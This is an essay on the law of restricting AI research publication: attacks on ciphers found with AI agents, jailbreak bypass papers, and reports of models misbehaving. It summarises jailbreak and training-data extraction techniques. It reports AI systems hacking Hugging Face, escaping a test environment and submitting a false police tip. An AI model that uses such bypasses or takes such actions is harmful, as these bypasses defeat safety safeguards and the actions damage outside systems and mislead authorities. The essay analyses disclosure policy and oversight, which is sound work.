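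The case does show two limits on secrecy. Two laboratories obtained similar results at nearly the same time, so silencing one would not have kept the finding secret for long, even in a slow and expensive field. Before the board saw his paper, Fouchier had also told a conference that the virus could become airborne and how few changes this took. Cutting the methods could not take back that information, from which any competent rival could infer that the experiment was worth trying. An AI company faces the same problem if it announces an attack on a widely used cipher but withholds the method. People learn from the announcement that they should replace the cipher, but attackers also learn that an attack exists.

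## Three manuscripts decided

No court is known to have ruled on a ban on an AI research paper, so any forecast for the three manuscripts depends on how judges have decided cases about bombs, viruses and car keys, and on what a government could prove about each paper. The outcome is easiest to predict for Manuscript C, about a model that broke rules during a test. It is hardest to predict for Manuscript A, the attack on a cipher, because its authors could win easily or could lose in one of the few situations where an American court might uphold a prior restraint.

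### The attack on HAWK

Nobody tried to stop publication of the real paper that Manuscript A most resembles. One researcher at Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on HAWK, the proposed digital signature scheme. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK relies on. The agents read the literature, tried ideas and checked their own attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

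To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to find the shortest step between two points of a huge grid. Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that a grid with about half as many dimensions is enough. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the attack roughly halves a key's strength. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated number of elementary operations needed to break the smaller of the two key sizes meant for real use fell from about 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to be practical.

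Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method. The accompanying code recovers a key for a small practice version of HAWK in under four hours on a large server, and rejects the real key sizes. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

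A government that wanted to stop the paper could have argued little from the flaw in HAWK, since nobody had deployed HAWK. Its best argument would have been that a hostile reader might try the same method on a cipher in use, because a non-specialist with $100,000 had found a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. Anthropic also published the prompts from its work on AES, but they mostly told the model not to give up. A reader would still need to get a comparable model, make a new discovery and find a victim, so an American judge could hardly call the harm direct or immediate.

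The authors could also have pointed out that HAWK was in a competition where the US standards agency publishes candidate schemes so that people will attack them, and that their paper kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard. In an earlier contest, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

A ban would therefore have failed in all three legal systems. A German court would have found that the paper endangered no constitutional value, because nobody relied on the scheme. Under Article 10, the government could not have shown a pressing social need for the ban.

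Wide use alone would not have changed these results, because the attack remains impractical at the real key sizes. The AES paper is an even clearer case. AES protects data almost everywhere, but Anthropic's attack covers only seven of the ten rounds in the 128-bit version and requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. The government has a better chance only if the attack is practical and people depend on the cipher.

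### A practical attack on a cipher in wide use

In its July post, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider how to respond if a model found such an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the methods behind their December findings secret, so a lawsuit would need an author who wanted to publish, such as a university group that had found the same weakness independently.

The government's strongest fact would be the NSA's warning, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing a broken encryption cipher does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Publishing an attack on encryption would therefore come close to the "irreparable" harm in Justice Stewart's test. Breaking a signature scheme does less lasting damage, because forged signatures become useless once people stop trusting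 the old keys.

Replacing the cipher also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Hospitals and local governments will presumably need longer.

The authors would answer that officials themselves saw no immediate threat, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. They would add that an order would keep the method from the wrong people, the academics who could check the result and search for related flaws. States that can afford to store foreign traffic for years are also the most likely to find the attack themselves. They already have a hint about where to look, because Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, publicly advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves,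 two very common kinds of cryptography.

This is a good argument against a long order but a weaker one against a short order, because many criminals who could not find the attack themselves could follow a paper. The authors might also say that users won't replace working systems until they see proof, but that argument is much weaker now that Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others have urged everyone to switch. The authors can also prove their claim without revealing the method, by recovering a key that an independent expert has generated.

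An American judge would probably build any order around that possibility. The authors could announce and demonstrate the attack and name the affected systems, but would have to withhold the method for a fixed number of months. Such an order could survive if the government proved, perhaps in a closed hearing, that the attack runs on equipment criminals can rent. No statute authorizes such an order, so the government would have to meet Stewart's test in full. An order against the whole paper should fail, because the government itself has announced that the weakness exists.

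In Germany, the obstacle to restricting publication is the lack of a statute. The police have a general power to avert danger, but it requires a concrete danger in a particular case and is a doubtful basis for such a serious restriction. Officials might also demand an export licence, as the Dutch government did from Ron Fouchier. If parliament passed a law limited to practical attacks on cryptography in use, with a short deadline, it would probably survive constitutional review. Teetzmann's stricter view would require a danger to life, so a threat to hospital systems might be enough, but a threat to bank accounts would not.

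Under Article 10, the authors would cite the Dutch travel-card case. *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, an article from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the court found a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression. A research group's notes on the case, *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), quote the judge as requiring an "urgent and obvious threat to society". But free bus travel is a less serious harm than the exposure of medical records, and the European Court of Human Rights gives states more latitude on national security. A short ban on publishing only the method would probably be upheld if a national judge had examined the evidence.

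A leak would probably reverse these results, most clearly in Strasbourg because of *Bluf!*.

### What 153 novices can prove

An expert can check an attack on a cipher by running it, but it is much harder to find out whether a paper about AI and biology would help somebody make a virus. Suppose Manuscript A instead described how researchers got a model to guide beginners through such work. The government could cite tests of what models know. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

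A judge would still ask whether the model's answers help someone working in a real laboratory. A court cannot apply Learned Hand's formula without some evidence of how probable the harm is. German and European judges need similar evidence to decide whether a ban is necessary and proportionate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

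Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the gap fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

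The models may still have helped despite this result. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

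The trial reveals even less about later models, because four new leading models came out while it was running. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, joining the right pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore seems to explain many failures that observers had attributed to poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The success rate of 12 in 29 may overstate the effect of good advice, though, because participants who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with.

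Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In November the AI company Reflection described a test of its new model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants had five hours to write a plan for rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. A court should give that test little weight, because it compared the two models only with each other, nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the sample was too small for statistical significance.

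When the evidence is this uncertain, the party with the burden of proof loses. In the United States the government bears that burden, so a ban on the hypothetical biology paper would probably fail. Officials could not meet Stewart's requirement that publication "surely" cause harm by pointing out that models have improved. In Germany, the judgment on genetically modified crops would give the government more support for a duty to notify the authorities than for a ban on publication.

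To ban publication, the government would also need evidence of what the paper adds for someone who may already have the model. Hong and colleagues instead measured what access to a model adds. A full trial would take too long, since theirs took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. But officials could give one group of testers the full manuscript and another a version without the method, then compare their progress after a few days. That would be modest evidence, though better than a general warning about pandemics.

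Forecasts could supply some of the missing probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found AI made novices five times as successful. A judge should treat that estimate cautiously, because a survey of experts and forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 and 27 percent for this trial, far above the actual rates.

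A broad ban on publishing capability findings would have kept this trial from the public. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the ethical risks of publication and authorized it. If a government could suppress such papers, courts would lose much of the evidence they need to judge the danger. The result for the biology paper would change if a good test showed that the manuscript itself enabled beginners to complete work they otherwise could not.

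### Manuscript B in three parts

Manuscript B describes a bypass that works on several public models. It reports that the safeguards can fail, how often they do, and exactly how to make them fail. A ban on the whole paper has to be justified for all of this information, most of which is harmless.

The claim that a bypass exists gives an attacker nothing to copy, but it helps companies that have built products on the model, since they may want to add their own protection. The government could argue that the news encourages other people to look for the method, but such general encouragement is far from the direct harm that American courts require. A European court would treat the claim as a contribution to a public debate.

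The success rates are slightly more useful to an attacker, who could compare them to find the weakest model, but customers can use the same comparison to avoid it. People also often underestimate low rates. If a bypass works 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer may want to call such a bypass unreliable, and readers can use the published rate to judge that claim. Suppressing the rates would therefore protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

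The working method is more dangerous, because an unskilled person could use it to get help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The authors would reply that other scientists need the method to check the success rates and test more models, and that developers can block it if they receive notice. Both arguments have some force, so the result depends on how serious the unlocked help is, whether anyone else has the method, and how long a repair takes.

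A ban on the method alone is easier to defend in each legal system. In the United States, such a ban is more narrowly tailored, and the government can argue from *Corley* that it targets what the prompt does. In Europe, it restricts the author less, so the government needs less evidence to justify it. The English order in the Volkswagen case was a ban of this kind.

Sometimes the method and the finding are inseparable. If the Fable 5 bypass was as simple as Anthropic maintains, describing it also discloses it. A ban on publishing the method would then suppress the scientific explanation too, and a court should treat it almost like a ban on the paper. The two are much easier to separate when the method is a long string of gibberish produced by a search program, because readers can understand the weakness without seeing the string.

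An American court would probably still refuse to block publication of the method. The government would have to prove grave harm that notifying the developers could not prevent, which is difficult when a company can repair its model overnight. A prosecution after publication would normally fail too, for lack of criminal intent. The government's chances would be best if the bypass reliably got models to give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and the developers needed a few more weeks to fix it.

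German prosecutors might try using section 202c of the criminal code, which punishes people who distribute programs for spying on data. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2009 that the section covers only programs designed or altered for such crimes, so a tool with lawful uses isn't illegal just because criminals could misuse it. A prompt in ordinary language is probably not a program, and bypassing a chatbot's safeguards does not necessarily involve access to protected data. The government would therefore need a new law. That law would probably be proportionate if it covered only the method, applied only to grave harm and lasted only as long as a repair required.

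Under Article 10, a similar short order would probably be lawful if the authors had refused to give the developers reasonable notice, but probably not if the developers had known about the bypass for months, as NXP had known about the flaw in its chip.

If a model's weights are public, the government could not promise to lift a publication restriction once the model is repaired. Suppressing the bypass method would also achieve little unless it works on closed models too, because users can strip out the safeguards themselves.

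### Manuscript C as public criticism

A ban on Manuscript C would be the hardest to defend. The paper criticizes a powerful product, and readers need it to judge the developer's assurances. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs on AI after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. People need to know what went wrong to debate such curbs sensibly.

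A government's most respectable argument would be that the paper shows how a model escaped its test environment, and that a hostile user could steer another model the same way. If the model was doing military work, officials could add that the logs reveal what the armed forces use it for. But an account of a failure mostly helps other developers prevent it, and OpenAI itself publicly reported on the Hugging Face incident. The government would struggle to persuade a judge that outsiders must keep quiet about events a developer could safely describe.

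An American court would almost certainly refuse to issue an order against the paper. A developer suing for defamation would have little more chance of success. A large AI company would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the authors knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. German courts also protect companies against false factual claims, but companies generally have to tolerate true ones. Before the European Court of Human Rights, the authors could rely on *Mustafa Erdoğan* and *Hertel*.

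The most likely exception is an author who tested the model for an intelligence agency and signed a secrecy agreement. That author could lose in an American court, as Frank Snepp did.

### Logs, trade secrets and open investigations

The logs are a separate problem from the analysis, and parts of them may be legitimately off limits.

**Victims' systems.** If the model broke into a real company, the logs may contain passwords, customer data or a way to exploit a flaw that the company has not repaired. The company never agreed to take part in the experiment. Even Volokh would not protect the publication of passwords, and courts everywhere would probably uphold an order to remove such details. EU data protection law requires member states to make exceptions for academic expression, but the authors would struggle to show why readers needed a customer's name. If a flaw is still unrepaired, a short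 delay in publication should be enough.

The order should not extend to the rest of the logs. Readers need the sequence of the model's actions to decide whether it misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. They can still decide this if the authors replace a server's address with a label.

A developer may object that the logs reveal trade secrets, such as hidden instructions, monitoring rules or the design of its tools. The outcome depends mainly on how the authors got the logs. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper, and Germany's Trade Secrets Act generally lets people examine products that are available to the public. Outside testers who recorded what a model did in their own account are therefore in a fairly strong position, although the terms of service may give the developer a contract claim. The German law also exempts disclosures that exercise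 freedom of expression, or that expose misconduct and can serve the public interest.

An employee who copied internal logs faces much more legal risk. American trade secret law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but not those who tell the public. The European Court of Human Rights may give more protection. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it found that Luxembourg had violated Article 10 by fining a man who gave a journalist confidential tax documents from the accounting firm where he worked. The court held that the public interest in corporate taxation outweighed the harm to the firm. The public interest in a dangerous model could be at least as strong, but relying on that comparison would be a considerable risk for an employee.

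**Open investigations.** In the United States, an open police investigation of the break-in would rarely justify barring people outside it from publishing. The Supreme Court held in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978) that a state could not punish a newspaper for accurately reporting a confidential inquiry into a judge. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), it held that a state could not forbid a grand jury witness to reveal his own testimony after the investigation had ended. So researchers may normally publish logs they made themselves, unless they have accepted a duty of secrecy.

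European law leaves more room for a delay. Section 353d of the German criminal code forbids publishing official documents from a criminal case word for word before a public hearing has dealt with them or the case has ended. That would not normally cover the researchers' own logs, but it could cover a police report about them. In *Bédat v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine for a journalist who had published material from a secret criminal investigation. A court could use that reasoning to delay particular passages if, for example, publication would warn a suspect, but it would be a poor reason for suppressing the researchers' conclusions about the model.

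### Likely results

The table assumes that the authors obtained their material lawfully and made no promise of secrecy. "Method" means the part of a paper that would let a reader carry out the attack or bypass.

| Finding | Restriction | Forum | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: HAWK attack as published | Any ban | All three | Fails, because nobody relied on the scheme | High |
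| A: practical attack on a cipher in wide use | Ban on the whole paper | All three | Fails | Moderate |
| A: the same attack | Order against the method for a fixed period | United States | Could go either way, depending on technical proof | Low |
| A: the same attack | Order against the method for a fixed period | Germany | Probably fails without a new statute; a narrow statute would probably survive | Moderate |
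| A: the same attack | Order against the method for a fixed period | Article 10 | Probably survives if it has a legal basis and a judge examines the evidence | Moderate |
| A: biology paper on a model's help to novices | Ban on publication | United States | Fails on the public evidence of 2026 | Moderate |
| B: existence of a bypass and success rates | Any ban | All three | Fails | High |
| B: working method | Order before publication | United States | Probably fails, unless it unlocks grave harm that developers need time to prevent | Moderate |
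| B: working method | Ban until repair, limited to grave harm | Germany | Needs a new statute, which would probably survive | Moderate |
| B: working method | Short order until repair | Article 10 | Probably survives if developers had no fair notice | Moderate |
| C: analysis of the failure | Any ban | All three | Fails | High |
| C: passwords, personal data and unrepaired flaws in the logs | Order to remove or delay them | All three | Survives | High |
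| C: a developer's trade secrets, seen through ordinary use | Order to remove them | United States and Germany | Probably fails, though a contract claim is possible | Moderate |
| C: logs relevant to an open investigation | Order to delay particular passages | United States | Probably fails | Moderate |
| C: logs relevant to an open investigation | Order to delay particular passages | Article 10 | Could survive if the investigators show a specific risk | Low |

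## Write a disclosure rule that would hold up

A court will nearly always reject a ban on a whole AI paper, but it may accept a short delay of the part that lets a reader do harm. A legislature has to build that difference into its disclosure rule, because the rule must survive constitutional review. Funders, journals and laboratories have more freedom, but researchers who distrust their rules will stop reporting dangerous results to them.

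### Five drafting choices

A ban on publication protects the public until someone else finds the result, so it makes most sense for a danger that nobody can fix. A delay gives people time to act and then lets other scientists check the work. American and European judges accept a delay more readily than a ban, although American courts still treat a compulsory delay as a prior restraint.

A disclosure rule can restrict a whole paper or only its method. Restricting the whole paper is easier to enforce, since nobody has to decide which paragraph is dangerous, but it keeps the weakness from people who could protect themselves if they knew about it. Withholding only the method deprives other scientists of their best means of checking the claim, so the rule should let them request it. American biosecurity advisers had a similar plan for the bird flu papers, but deciding who qualified was a problem,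 so the rule should define that in advance.

An order that delays publication "until the flaw is repaired" lasts about as long as the danger, but it lets a slow developer keep a paper secret indefinitely. An order with a fixed end date may expire before the flaw is repaired. The best compromise is a fixed end date that a reviewer can extend on new evidence.

An expert should assess the danger of publishing a paper, and someone independent of both the author and the government should make the decision. Officials may know about threats that outsiders don't, and the public can hold them to account, but they also have a motive to suppress papers that embarrass the government. An expert can tell whether a jailbreak still works but may be the author's rival. Even good experts can judge too early, as the biosecurity board showed when it reversed its advice.

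A process without an appeal is faster and exposes the secret to fewer people. The lack of an appeal matters little when a company is deciding about its own work, but a state that denies an author a prompt hearing may lose in court for that reason alone.

The table gives the version of each choice that the precedents best support.

| Choice | Legislature | Funder or journal | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
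| Delay or ban | Delay by court order | Advance notice, with no veto for the funder | Delay by default, and a ban only if no repair is possible |
| Method or result | Method only | Method only, with access for scientists who need to check it | Method only, with an announcement of the result |
| Period | A few weeks, renewable on new evidence | 30 to 90 days | A date for reconsidering, set when the laboratory withholds the work |
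| Reviewer | A judge, advised by an independent expert | Outside experts, who advise the author or editor | Staff outside the product team and at least one outsider |
| Appeal | A higher court, within days | An independent panel | An outsider who may publish a disagreement |

The rule gives the funder no veto over publication, because such a veto was the flaw in the contract Stanford refused. A journal may reject a paper, but it should not stop the authors from taking it elsewhere.

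### Staged disclosure in software

Software security already has a rule of this kind. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the company and names a publication date. The company confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users. The researcher then announces the flaw, and publishes the full technical details once users have had time to install the patch. This staged disclosure informs people roughly in the order in which they can act on the problem.

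Organizations that disclose software flaws give companies different amounts of notice before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the company issues a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days before giving details. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120 days.

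Having a deadline matters more than how long it is, so a statute or grant agreement that adopts staged disclosure should state that naming a date is not a threat. Otherwise a judge may treat naming a date as bad faith, as Justice Birss did in the Volkswagen case.

Secrets that many companies share are harder to keep. In June 2017 researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected most modern processors. Everyone agreed to hold publication until 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system's public code and began to guess the reason, so the researchers published six days early.

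### Flaws that nobody can patch

Staged disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. A developer can usually block one jailbreak prompt, but the weakness that made it work often remains. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues described a program that searches for near-gibberish strings that defeat the safeguards of several models. They shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The companies could block the strings in the paper, but anyone could run the program to get new ones.

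It can also be hard to tell when a developer has repaired a model. Anthropic's filter against the Fable 5 bypass refuses some harmless requests, and a developer could later loosen such a filter because customers complain. An order should end on a fixed date, because if it ended on "repair", people would argue about every such change.

One bypass may work on a dozen models whose developers compete and work at different speeds. Notifying only one developer leaves the others' customers exposed on the day of publication, while notifying all of them creates a dozen places from which the method can leak. For a model with public weights, notice only gives the companies that run it a chance to add their own filters.

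No single vendor can fix a widely used cipher after an attack is found, either. Its users have to replace it, so researchers have to announce the attack first, allow time for replacement, and only then publish the method. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement of December 2026 amounts to the announcement. The order is reversed for a finding of alignment failure, because whoever the model harmed most needs to hear first.

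AI researchers have borrowed the software practice where it fits. In August 2023 a group including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini told OpenAI that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reveal passages from its training data. They published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. In 2024 Anthropic warned other developers before publishing a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

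Reporting still depends on each company's own program. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who had proposed the safe harbor for testers, argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) for a standard flaw report and a shared system that sends it to every affected developer. That would handle a flaw shared by a dozen models better than any notice period.

The closest thing to an official time limit comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they let in, as long as the evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would increase a systemic risk. The company is the first to judge whether the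 exception applies, which gives it considerable discretion.

### Laws that make developers publish

Most recent AI legislation instead makes developers disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards and only requires developers to explain whether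 and how they manage such risks.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, and the Hugging Face hack would probably not have met it. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

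SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the reason. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymized annual summary.

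New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it close to the California law, including the rule on redactions. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can write detailed rules. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Some first reports will be inaccurate because of the short deadline, so the law lets developers amend them.

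The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. SB 53 has no such exemption, though hardly any university could afford to train a model above its threshold.

Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice turns this into deadlines:

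- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Nasr and Carlini's group would have needed neither exemption, because the Act's duties apply to those who provide or use a system, not to people who study someone else's.

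None of the three laws stops an outsider from publishing. They may even weaken the case for banning publication, because a government that receives prompt confidential reports can learn about a danger and respond to it without silencing the author.

### The challenge to California's transparency laws

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so a developer can challenge a duty to publish. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three possible standards in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Strict scrutiny is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which mostly means speech connected with a sale. The most lenient standard, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements, and most disclosure laws pass it.

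Elon Musk's company xAI is testing these standards by challenging a different California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 required topics, including the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets. Swift (2026) reports that the company compares the information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredient label.

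In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he declined to use the *Zauderer* standard and, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later.

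The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend it for now, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. A lawyer who filed a brief for California's side told Transformer that the courts would probably favor the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speakers against the government, also argued for a relaxed standard, saying that accurate facts about products help people make informed decisions.

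Nine days before the hearing, the same court decided a climate case that may show which disclosure rules it will uphold. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the judges let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority considered these reports commercial speech because they were factual and relevant to investors. The majority applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and found it probably unconstitutional.

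A companion law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk fared no better. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling was divided and preliminary, and a larger panel could still review it.

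On this reasoning, training-data summaries and incident reports look fairly safe, because they state facts about the developer's own work. The catastrophic-risk summaries that SB 53 makes developers publish are more open to challenge, because assessing such a risk requires prediction. California's best reply is that developers report their own assessments, made under their own frameworks, and the state does not tell them what to conclude. Filing the summaries confidentially would not fully solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies assess risks to children, even though those reports went to the state on request and not to the public.

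A legislature should therefore ask for facts, such as which tests the developer ran, the results and what went wrong. It should put any demand for opinions in a separate section and include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes that section down. SB 53 has such a clause. In the climate case, a trial judge must still decide whether the valid reporting duty can remain in force without the invalid one.

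### The METR redactions

Two events of 2026 fell outside all of these duties. In November, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

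That reason may be sincere, since faster progress everywhere would leave less time for safety work. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because the other developers are its competitors. SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, so it probably doesn't cover an outside group's assessment. Even if it did, the company would decide whether its own reason justified the redaction.

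A better rule would have required Anthropic to label each redaction as a trade secret or a public danger, because a danger may last longer than a trade secret's value. METR would have stated whether the hidden evidence made its estimate stronger or weaker, and filed the full version with a regulator. Anthropic would have had to justify the redactions again after a year. Forcing Anthropic to publish everything would have gone too far, because it would have had a serious trade secret claim and, if it is right about the danger, publication would have caused the harm it feared.

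### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the episode on 9 October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

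Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was in prospect. Lowering the threshold would not have been enough. Both laws count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so a developer could avoid missing the deadline by not reading its logs. Here, part of the delay came before the deadline would have started to run.

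The rule should set two time limits. A developer that gives a model live internet access during a test should have to check within, say, a week what the model did to outside systems, and tell anyone affected within 72 hours of finding a problem. The police needed to know only which tip was false and when it arrived, in case a detective had taken it seriously. An explanation of why the model sent it could wait. American courts would probably uphold such a duty, since the notice would contain only facts about the developer's own operations.

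### A clause for working bypasses

Suppose a legislature worried about jailbreaks began with this text:

> No person may publish research that could help others misuse an advanced AI model without the Agency's approval. The Agency may refuse approval in the interest of public safety.

In the United States this clause is a licence for speech without the safeguards that *Freedman* requires, because the Agency has no deadline and never has to go to court or prove anything. The clause also uses the word "could", which defeated the Nebraska order. In Germany it fails as censorship before any weighing of interests. The European Court of Human Rights would doubt that an author could foresee which papers it covers, and would certainly find it broader than necessary, since it covers results and criticism as well as methods.

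A repaired version turns the procedure around and makes the government apply to a judge:

> (1) The Agency may ask a court to delay publication of a working method for bypassing an AI model's safeguards. It must prove that the method gives substantial help in making a weapon capable of mass killing, that publication will directly and immediately cause grave harm, and that notice to the developers cannot prevent that harm. (2) The court must read the full manuscript and hear the author and an independent expert. It may bar publication of the method for up to seven days while it decides. (3) An order lasts at most 30 days and ends at once if the method becomes public. The court may renew it once, on new evidence. (4) No order may cover the existence of a bypass, its success rate, a general explanation of the weakness or an account of a model's misconduct. (5) An author who gave every developer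 known to be affected 30 days' notice is not liable for publishing the method, unless the author intended to help someone commit a crime.

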